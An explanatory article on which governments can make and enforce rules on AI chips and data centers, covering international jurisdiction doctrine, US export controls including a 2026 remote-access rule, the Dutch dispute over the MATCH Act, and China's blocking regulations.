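# Jurisdictional conflicts between domestic and international authority to enforce AI compute rules

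## Compute rules and the kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction over AI compute, or computing power, is the legal authority to make and enforce rules about the chips and data centers that train and run artificial intelligence. Much of this hardware is located in one country, belongs to a company from another and serves customers from a third, so several governments can have a legal claim on the same machines. International law allows many of these claims to coexist but is far stricter about who may enforce them, and most disputes over enforcing compute rules arise from that difference.

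### Why governments regulate chips

A compute rule is a legal limit or duty attached to AI chips, data centers, or the amount of computation used to train a model. Governments turned to compute because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are hard to control. Anyone can copy them and send them abroad in minutes, whereas chips are physical objects. A large model needs hundreds or thousands of chips, housed in buildings that draw megawatts of electricity. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), attribute regulators' ability to observe, measure and withhold compute to this physical bulk.

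The supply chain is also narrow. The American company Nvidia leads the market in designing AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan dominates their fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chips from five designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. A government with authority over one of these companies therefore has some influence over AI hardware outside its own territory.

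The main compute rules in force are export controls and training thresholds. Export controls restrict which chips may go to which buyers. Training thresholds put duties on a developer once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. That amount is a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and a Californian law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26.

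US export controls measure the speed of the chip instead. Their metric, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824 (989 × 16).

To compare fleets of chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

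An export control applies to an object wherever it goes, while a training threshold applies to a company's activity, which may take place on rented machines in a country where the company has no office. A company can therefore use a cluster that complies with export controls and still be subject to a training threshold. Some governments have also begun to add registration duties. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

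No international treaty limits AI compute. Researchers have written draft agreements, but every compute rule now in force is domestic or European Union law.

### The grounds for making law

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three kinds. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make its law apply to a person, thing or act. Adjudicative jurisdiction is its authority to apply that law to someone through a court or tribunal. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel or punish by official action, such as a search, a seizure or an arrest. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, uses this division in its Restatements, which are influential summaries of the law. Ryngaert (2021) explains in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* that the three are kept apart because different rules govern each.

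A state needs a ground for prescriptive jurisdiction, and the accepted grounds are broad. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) lists the ones that matter for compute.

- **Territory.** A state may regulate conduct, people and things within its borders. This is the obvious basis for rules on a data center.
- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own nationals, companies included, wherever they act. A government can use this ground to tell a domestic cloud company how to run its servers abroad.
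- **Effects.** A state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect within its territory.
- **Protection of the state.** A state may regulate certain conduct by foreigners abroad if it is directed against the state's security or a few other core interests.

International law also recognizes universal jurisdiction over a few offenses that concern every state, such as piracy, but AI training is not one of them.

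The last two grounds in the list are hard to apply to compute. The 1987 text covers conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect at home. The 2018 edition, as reproduced in H2O's open legal casebook *Territorial Principle*, covers only conduct that has such an effect. A training run that has not yet harmed anyone fits the older wording badly and the newer wording worse, unless a government can show that the run is already changing something inside its borders. Protection of the state is similarly hard to invoke, because a foreign company training a commercial chatbot is not clearly directing anything against any state's security, even if an army could later use the same model.

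The 2018 edition bases the separate grounds on a more general test, a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. Ryngaert regrets that the edition does not define this connection further, since some territorial links are very weak. He asks, for example, whether a payment between two foreigners is connected to the United States merely because a bank there cleared the dollars. The same question arises for a chip whose only link to the United States is that engineers in California designed it.

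Often more than one state has a valid ground for jurisdiction, and no settled rule ranks their claims. Under the 1987 edition, even a state with a valid ground had to hold back where regulating would be unreasonable, after weighing its own interests against those of other states. The edition presented this as a duty under customary international law, the unwritten law that states create through consistent practice. The 2018 edition found too little practice to support such a duty and demoted reasonableness to a principle for interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert agrees about custom but argues that a duty to weigh other states' interests can still be drawn from general principles such as non-intervention, proportionality and the ban on abusing a right. Courts have given that argument little support. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurers based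 in Britain who already answered to a British regime, and in *Wood Pulp* (1988), the European Court of Justice showed no inclination to balance interests either.

### The Lotus judgment

The classic authority on jurisdiction both to make and to enforce law is the Lotus case. On August 2, 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight people. Three days later, after the Lotus had reached Constantinople, Turkish officials asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to come ashore and give evidence, and arrested him. A Turkish court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the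 International Court of Justice.

France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, while Turkey replied that it needed only the absence of a rule against it. The Court sided with Turkey in 1927. On enforcement, it held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. But it also held that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" in applying their laws to events abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions. The Court found no prohibition that covered Demons. The deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory for this purpose, and many countries already prosecuted offenses whose effects occurred in their own territory.

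Turkey arrested the lieutenant on its own soil. Had Turkish police gone to Marseille to arrest him, they would have violated the strict half of the judgment, however good Turkey's claim to apply its law. Similarly, a government may declare that its compute rule covers a cluster on another continent, but its inspectors may not enter the building unless the state where it is located agrees, either case by case or in advance through a treaty.

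The permissive half of the Lotus judgment was controversial from the start. *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records that the judges split six to six and the President's casting vote decided the case, though Moore's own objection concerned only one article of the Turkish penal code. Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, attacked the premise that under international law "every door is open unless it is closed". Treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 later reversed the specific result, so that after a collision on the high seas, only the flag state of the accused officer's ship or the officer's state of nationality may now prosecute.

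Most international lawyers today disapprove of the *Lotus* judgment, as Serdy (2026) concedes while defending it. He observes that modern textbooks list the situations in which a state has jurisdiction, whereas the Court looked for prohibitions. In practice the two approaches lead to the same result more often than the dispute suggests, because the modern grounds for jurisdiction are broad and several states can satisfy them at once. Serdy does not object to such overlap in itself, but he worries that a state with a weak link will act first and displace the law of a state with a stronger one. These criticisms do not affect the judgment's bar on enforcing law in another state's territory, which remains firmly established.

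States have meanwhile made more use of their freedom to legislate. *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body on international law, reports that states increasingly claim jurisdiction over people and acts abroad, partly because of the growth of multinational corporations.

Sovereignty in the traditional sense, which is the one that matters for enforcement, is a state's supreme authority within its own territory, including its right to keep other states' officials from exercising power there. Writers on AI policy often mean something else by the word. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes "interdependence sovereignty", a government's ability to regulate what flows across its borders. In political speeches, "sovereign AI" tends to mean not depending on foreign suppliers. A country can have full traditional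 sovereignty and very little of the other kinds.

### Where the chips stand and who controls them

If states have the strongest power to enforce rules within their own territory, the locations of data centers roughly show which states can enforce compute rules. Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first attempt to map these locations. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centers in one area. For each region they recorded which of Nvidia's main AI chips, if any, customers could rent. They also interviewed ten experts.

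They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips, with 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Higher-quality chips were even more concentrated, with only nine regions offering the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The researchers called the 17 countries with chips fit for training large models the "Compute North", and the 13 countries with only older chips, better suited to running finished models, the "Compute South". All other countries were in a "Compute Desert". They argued that a Compute North government could insist on checking a model before training starts, while a Compute South government could at most control which finished models run on local machines.

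The method records which types of chip are on offer in a region but not how many, a large gap that the researchers acknowledge. Cloud companies guard those figures closely, and none of the ten interviewees would or could supply any. Compute may be countable in principle, but outsiders have not been able to count the chips. The census also left out private clusters and custom chips such as Google's. The OECD has since adopted the method for its own statistics in *The geography of AI compute*, with the same limitation on quantities.

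In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu extend their earlier count to nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. They separate three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, including 26 regions in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. At least 61 of the American-run regions are therefore outside the United States. Chip supply is even more concentrated, with most chips coming from Nvidia.

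Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to use this pattern to measure legal reach. From public reports, they recorded the operator's nationality for 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value, which the researchers used as a proxy for computing capacity. They then took an industry estimate that 54 percent of world capacity is on American soil and added the American-operated share of the rest, which gives a total of about 76 percent (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). By this estimate, the United States could assert jurisdiction, by territory or nationality, over about three quarters of the world's compute.

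The figure is rough because no operator could be identified for 36 percent of the investment value, Chinese projects are underreported, and the 54 percent comes from a survey of hyperscale data centers, which are the largest and may not represent the rest. Still, a different method gives a roughly similar result. Epoch AI, counting chips by owner, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

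The 76 percent figure describes possible claims. Richardson and colleagues say that a claim becomes control only if the government has enforcement power, the company cooperates, or an international agreement helps. The American government has a legal argument for jurisdiction over a server hall in Frankfurt or Mumbai, but the German or Indian government controls the police there.

### One cluster and five governments

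Several governments can claim jurisdiction over the same computing power. In one example, a developer headquartered in China rents 1,000 H100 chips in a Malaysian data center owned by a Singaporean firm. Nvidia designed the chips in the United States, and TSMC made them in Taiwan.

The cluster is small by current standards, about one part in 20,000 of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, but it could still pass 10^25 FLOP in a little under ten months. This assumes the chips run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a well-run training job, which is about 4 × 10^17 operations a second.

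| Government | Link to the cluster | Possible ground for applying its law | What it can do on its own territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The chips stand there | Territory | Inspect the building, seize the chips, shut the site down |
| Singapore | The data center's owner is Singaporean | Nationality | Fine or prosecute the firm, order it to end the lease |
| China | The developer has its headquarters there | Nationality | Order the developer to stop or report, punish its managers |
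| United States | Nvidia designed the chips there | Disputed: origin of the technology, effects, protection of the state | Penalize Nvidia, refuse licenses for further chips |
| Taiwan | TSMC made the chips there | Territory, over manufacture and export | Refuse export permits, penalize exporters |

Malaysia is the host state, meaning the chips are on its territory, and it is the only one of the five states that can send an official to unplug them. The other four have to work through people and property within their own reach, or ask Malaysia to act.

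Singapore's claim is nearly as straightforward, because a state may regulate its own companies abroad. So is China's, if the company that signed the lease is Chinese. But developers often rent through a subsidiary, and international law normally gives a company the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. If a subsidiary registered in Singapore signed the lease, China's formal authority is over the parent company, which controls the subsidiary, and Singapore gains a second link to the cluster.

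The American claim is the hardest to classify. In the example, neither the developer nor the owner is American, and no person or machine need be in the United States. US export law still applies to the chips because of where their technology came from, and it sometimes applies to their remote use as well. Supporters can describe this as a territorial claim over technology that left American soil, or as protection of national security. Critics can answer that a chip has no nationality and that the link is too weak to be a genuine connection. Taiwan runs its own export controls, although most governments do not recognize it as a state, and it has a strong claim over the export itself. That claim is much weaker once the chips are in Malaysia.

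The European Union would also have a basis for jurisdiction if the developer offered the finished model to European customers, because its rules apply to models on the European market wherever they were trained.

All of these governments can legislate for the cluster at once, and apart from the disputed American claim, none of them breaks international law by doing so. But their orders can conflict. If Singapore tells the owner to end the lease and Malaysia tells it to keep the site running, each order rests on an accepted ground, and neither government has to give way. The owner will probably obey whichever government can hurt it more, which depends on where it keeps its money, staff and servers.

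## How US export law reaches chips and data centers abroad

The American claim on the Malaysian cluster comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies mainly to goods with both civilian and military uses. Whether the regulations apply depends more on the item than on who has it or where it is. Once a chip is "subject to the EAR", American law can govern what anyone does with it in any country, even after a resale.

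### US origin and the share of US content

US export law reaches chips abroad most directly through their origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which defines the regulations' jurisdiction, covers every item in the United States, including items in transit, and every item of US origin, wherever it is.

A license may then be necessary to export the item from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or make an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A transfer need not involve movement. If a company in Brazil leaves an American server in the same rack but starts using it for missile design, it has made a transfer and may need a US license.

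Many items subject to the regulations don't need a license. Whether an item needs one depends on its classification, destination, user and use. The most powerful AI chips, including the H100, fall under classification 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

Foreign-made goods come under US export law if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, called the de minimis level. The level is normally 25 percent, but it is 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. A German instrument worth $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled American parts is therefore subject to the regulations if the seller ships it to Iran, but not to Brazil. The seller is responsible for the calculation.

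For some products, the de minimis level is zero. These include a class of immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits with light that passes through water. Any controlled American content brings such a machine under US law if the buyer will use it for advanced chips, unless the exporting country has the same machine on its own control list. Japan listed this equipment in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so the zero level does not apply to their exporters.

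### The foreign direct product rule

TSMC made the Malaysian cluster's chips in Taiwan, so neither their origin nor their parts obviously link them to the United States. US law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies export controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment.

A foreign-made item can meet this test in two ways. It may be the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as a chip that a foreign foundry makes from controlled American designs. Or it may come from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is the direct product of such technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine based on American technology can therefore bring a production line's output under the rule, even if the chip's designers are local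 and the machine came from a third country.

On its own, this test would cover a large share of the world's electronics, so the regulations use about ten versions of it, each limited by product, destination, buyer or use. One applies to goods for certain companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign organizations. The Bureau used an early form of it in 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign chipmakers. Another version applies to parts for supercomputers in China, and there, whether US law applies depends partly on what the seller knows. For example, a Korean component may be outside the regulations until its maker learns that the buyer will put it into a Chinese supercomputer.

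The version for advanced computing covers AI chips and the servers that contain them. It applies when the seller knows that the item is "destined to any location worldwide", so it has no real geographical limit. An H100 made in Taiwan is thus subject to US law in Malaysia, Norway or anywhere else. Its owner does not necessarily need a license there, and Washington has changed the license requirements several times since 2022.

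### From the buyer's location to its headquarters

The Bureau's first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, mainly targeted shipments to China. A Chinese company could still set up a subsidiary elsewhere and buy chips for it. The Bureau closed this route in November 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Since then, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the company takes delivery in another country. Country Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

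In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to put the whole world under one licensing system. It did so through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain closed AI models. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes three tiers of countries. Tier 1 countries would have been exempt, Tier 2 countries could expect approval, and Tier 3 countries, such as China, could expect refusal. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, the month full compliance was due, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

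The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters were unsure which parts of the system still applied. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that the headquarters test predated the Diffusion Rule and remained in force.

Chinese developers could still rent chips. In January 2009 the Bureau had advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer that needed a license to buy 1,000 H100s for a building in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips in the same building from another company without one.

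### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this opening with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the government has considered public comments. According to the Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment.

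The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will give "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The license is required even if the company gets access indirectly, such as through an intermediary that resells the capacity.

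This control applies no matter which foreign country the data center is in. Chips for a data center in Norway need a license on the same terms as chips for one in Malaysia. Some press reports confused the control with a separate list of five countries in the same rule.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. At about 15,824 TPP per chip, 759 H100s exceed that threshold, as do about 330 of Google's faster TPUv7 chips. This is a small amount by the standards of frontier AI. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the US threshold measures capacity, regardless of how long the chips run, so a Chinese company can keep 750 H100s running for years without the operator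 needing a license under section 744.24.

It could also try to split its order among several buildings, so the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five sites with 300 H100s each count as 1,500 chips if the operator runs them as one system, but are counted separately if each site is independent. It is less clear how the rule treats a large cloud company, whose sites may share a network without sharing every job. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster name the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key subjects for comment. They also advise operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

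The license requirement depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. An operator that leases 1,000 chips to an unknown shell company in Singapore would find it hard to claim ignorance. Putting covered American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the control, because section 744.24 has no de minimis level.

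The control continues after delivery. Suppose that a foreign operator buys chips to serve a local bank and two years later leases them to a Chinese developer. Although the chips have not moved, the change of use is an in-country transfer, and the operator must obtain a US license first. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale.

Formally, the Bureau is still regulating an item. Wiley Rein's lawyers observe that the rule only narrows the old position on cloud services. Oddly, a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia appears to be outside section 744.24, because no chip leaves the United States or changes use abroad.

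Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to such customers when the rule appeared must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would block their next shipment of chips. Morrison Foerster's lawyers consider the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier leases contestable.

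Under the rule, the Bureau will review applications case by case rather than reject them all. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social networks show to users, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also now requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Bureau sees an unusually high risk that buyers there will secretly pass the chips on (diversion). The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting other officials.

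Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this license if the supplier files certain reports. An American cloud company can thus equip a new data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. This gives American companies a commercial advantage and steers chips toward operators with American parents, over which the United States has a more conventional claim to jurisdiction, based on nationality. An American operator would still need a license under section 744.24 to let a large Chinese customer use its chips.

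The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that governments tolerating evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies that take part in it may be added to the Entity List or temporarily barred from receiving US exports.

When a chip foundry exports certain advanced logic chips, US rules presume that they are AI chips for data centers unless the foundry can show otherwise. The Bureau has now reduced the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in countries that need a license for AI chips. Some of the changes also depend on the location of the designer's ultimate parent, so a Chinese-owned design company cannot always avoid them by moving to a third country.

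Finally, the rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licensing system and its control on model weights. It keeps the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced computing, so the United States retains worldwide jurisdiction over AI chips.

### The Malaysian cluster under the rule

The 1,000 H100s in the example have a total TPP of 15,824,000, about a third above the threshold. They are subject to US law through the foreign direct product rule, and the tenant is headquartered in China, so section 744.24 covers them. The result would be the same if the tenant signed the lease through a Singaporean subsidiary, because the US license requirement depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

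| Situation | US license |
|---|---|
| The owner orders the chips after the rule took effect | Needed because Malaysia is the destination, and also under section 744.24 if the seller knows about the Chinese tenant |
| The chips are in place and the Chinese tenant arrives later | The owner needs one before the lease starts |
| The lease was already running on November 19, 2026 | The owner needs one by February 17, 2027 |
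| The developer rents only 700 of the chips, with no other such customer and no linked site | None under section 744.24 |
| The tenant is a Malaysian bank with no Chinese parent | None under section 744.24 |

If the Bureau refuses a license and the owner continues anyway, nothing immediately happens to the cluster, because Malaysian police have no duty to enforce the American decision. The Bureau can stop the owner from buying more American technology and can impose penalties on any of its assets or business partners within US jurisdiction. Chinese law, however, may penalize the owner for complying with the US decision. A company has a strong reason to comply if it expects to replace its chips every few years, but much less to lose if it plans to use its present hardware until it wears out and has no business in America.

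### The MATCH Act and the Dutch objections

The United States uses similar legal tools to restrict exports of chip-making machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created a version of the direct product rule for certain chip-making equipment going to China and other embargoed countries. This version can cover a Dutch machine merely because it contains a chip from a plant that relies on specified American technology. But the license requirement excludes exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls.

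The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would set a deadline for such toleration. According to *Roundup* (2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing the equipment. If an ally had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to equipment from that country.

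The bill would cover immersion lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light and support for equipment already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so without that support a Chinese factory could gradually lose the use of equipment it already owns.

ASML has the most at stake. In mid-November the Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch formally rejected the bill on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk. On November 26 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its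 policies dictated to it".

Xinhua has an obvious interest in a quarrel between Washington and its allies, but its report mostly relays what Sjoerdsma told parliament. The minister said the government's main priority was to get the bill out of the annual US defense authorization act, because being attached to the act had made the bill much more likely to pass. Sjoerdsma also planned to raise the bill with EU trade ministers on November 30. Ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the government to go further and urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

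Despite these efforts, Congress had put the bill into the defense legislation by December 9, and Sjoerdsma was lobbying in Washington, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, said that Europe must decide its own economic future. The bill becomes law only if Congress passes the defense legislation and the president signs it.

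The Netherlands already restricts some of this equipment, so the dispute is mainly over who decides the restrictions. A matching Dutch law would be more useful to Washington than an extension of US law, because Dutch customs officers can stop a machine at the port and Dutch prosecutors can charge the exporter. US officials can do neither in the Netherlands. The bill would use a broad claim of US lawmaking authority as leverage to get the Netherlands to enforce the controls itself.

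### Whether jurisdiction can follow an item

No international court has ruled on whether a state can keep jurisdiction over a product wherever it goes. Under the *Lotus* approach, critics of the US claim would have to find a rule against it, while the modern approach would require the United States to show an accepted jurisdictional link.

The territorial argument is that because the United States may refuse to let its technology leave the country, it may presumably also set conditions on export, including on resale. Arms exporters routinely set such conditions. In January 2023, Poland asked for Germany's permission before sending German-made Leopard tanks to Ukraine, and few people thought the request an insult to Polish sovereignty.

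Buyers can also be said to consent to US jurisdiction. Sales contracts often require the customer to follow US export law, and the regulations include a model certificate that suppliers can use to tell customers that an item may be subject to that law. A company that wants to avoid US jurisdiction can buy other chips, though there are few alternatives for large AI clusters.

The remaining defense is security. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that access to enough advanced chips, even remotely, can help a foreign state develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. On this view, where the chips are located does not matter, because the finished model can be sent anywhere.

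The European Community rejected much of this reasoning in 1982. The Reagan administration was trying to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, and had extended its controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology. The Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that it knew of no rule allowing a state to claim jurisdiction over people abroad because of the goods they hold. It also objected to the American practice of encouraging foreign companies to submit to US controls by contract.

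That September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the US ban. The judge found that neither nationality, protection of the state nor effects justified the American claim to jurisdiction. The ban applied to Sensor because of its ownership, so the judgment did not settle whether a country can claim jurisdiction based on technology. Reagan lifted the controls in November, but the legal disagreement remained.

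The European objection is stronger against some of the present links than against others. A buyer who receives an American-made server under a known re-export condition has a real connection to the United States and has accepted the condition. The connection is weaker for a chip made in Taiwan, because the chip may never have been in the United States.

The consent argument is weakest for a change of use under section 744.24. An owner who bought chips secondhand may have promised nothing to an American supplier. Even a direct buyer in 2024 could read the Bureau's advice that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, so that purchase is hard to treat as consent to the 2026 rule. The Leopard comparison does not help much, because arms importers normally give an express undertaking before delivery.

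The security argument is more plausible for a large cluster serving a foreign army than for every commercial tenant above 758 H100s. The exemption for recommender systems makes the rule somewhat more proportionate. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and less advanced chips. If the US government will consider allowing those sales, it is hard to argue that an H100 rented in Malaysia threatens US security. The Bureau can reasonably answer that it wants to examine both transactions and that a license requirement lets it do so.

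Defenders can also point out that companies around the world have obeyed American re-export rules for decades. This is weak evidence of a legal right, since a company may comply only because it fears losing its suppliers. Imitation by other states might be stronger evidence. In October 2025, China issued a comparable rule for foreign products containing its rare earths, though it later suspended the rule.

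On balance, the American claim is defensible for goods exported under clear conditions, but doubtful when one foreigner leases foreign-made chips to another. That doubt matters most if the US government tries to fine or prosecute a foreign owner, and much less if it only stops further sales, because a state is normally free, apart from its trade commitments, to decide what its own companies may export and to whom. A foreign court could not make Nvidia deliver more chips even if it considered section 744.24 unlawful.

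## Laws that forbid obeying a foreign compute rule

A government that objects to American chip controls can punish companies for obeying them, though it cannot make Nvidia deliver chips. It usually does this through a blocking law, which forbids people to comply with a specified foreign law or measure. China has expanded its blocking laws since 2021 and has threatened companies that follow US guidance on chips, but as of early December 2026, no published Chinese order blocks a foreign rule on AI chips.

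### How a blocking law works

A blocking law forbids the people subject to it from complying with specific foreign measures. Legislators can name those measures in the law itself, as in the European Union, or let officials choose them, as in China. If a company complies anyway, the government can fine it, and anyone who lost business as a result can usually sue it for damages. Officials can normally grant exemptions, because a strict ban could ruin a company that depends on the foreign country.

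A blocking law leaves the foreign penalty in place and adds a second one for companies that comply with the foreign rule to avoid it. If defying a US compute rule would cost a company $50 million in lost business and defying China's blocking law would cost it $5 million, the company will probably obey the US rule and pay the Chinese penalty. Blocking works better when the blocking state is the company's larger market, or when the foreign government is reluctant to punish companies from partner countries.

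### China's Decree 835

China's Commerce Ministry issued the country's first general blocking rules in January 2021. They cover foreign measures that wrongly restrict normal trade between Chinese parties and a third country. Chinese parties affected by such a measure must report it within 30 days. In April 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Decree 835, the Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction, which rank above the 2021 rules and are not limited to third-country trade. The decree can apply to foreign measures including export controls, according to the law firm White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations*.

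Under Article 6, the Ministry of Justice leads efforts to identify improper measures. Sinocism's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), a translation of the first six articles, lists what officials must consider: whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an "appropriate nexus" (a suitable link) to the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and organizations. Officials may also consider "other factors".

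The nexus test resembles the "genuine connection" of the 2018 Restatement and is well suited to challenging the US remote-access rule. When a Singaporean company leases chips in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, the lease has little connection to the United States beyond the chips' technology. But the decree does not define "appropriate" or explain how to weigh the factors. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* calls the standard deliberately broad and warns that companies will find it hard to predict which measures it covers.

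Article 4 asserts China's own right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate nexus to China, so China does not reject extraterritorial law as such. If a foreign state claims jurisdiction over the same conduct, the article suggests a treaty, diplomacy or talks between the responsible agencies.

Once officials have identified an improper measure, the Ministry of Justice may announce it, and no organization or individual may carry it out or help to do so. The Chinese lawyers Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering*, treat the announcement as the start of blocking. Chinese citizens and organizations with special reasons to comply with the measure can ask the ministry for permission. Article 6 provides no such procedure for foreign companies. CMS's lawyers knew of no public example of how the ministry handles a request.

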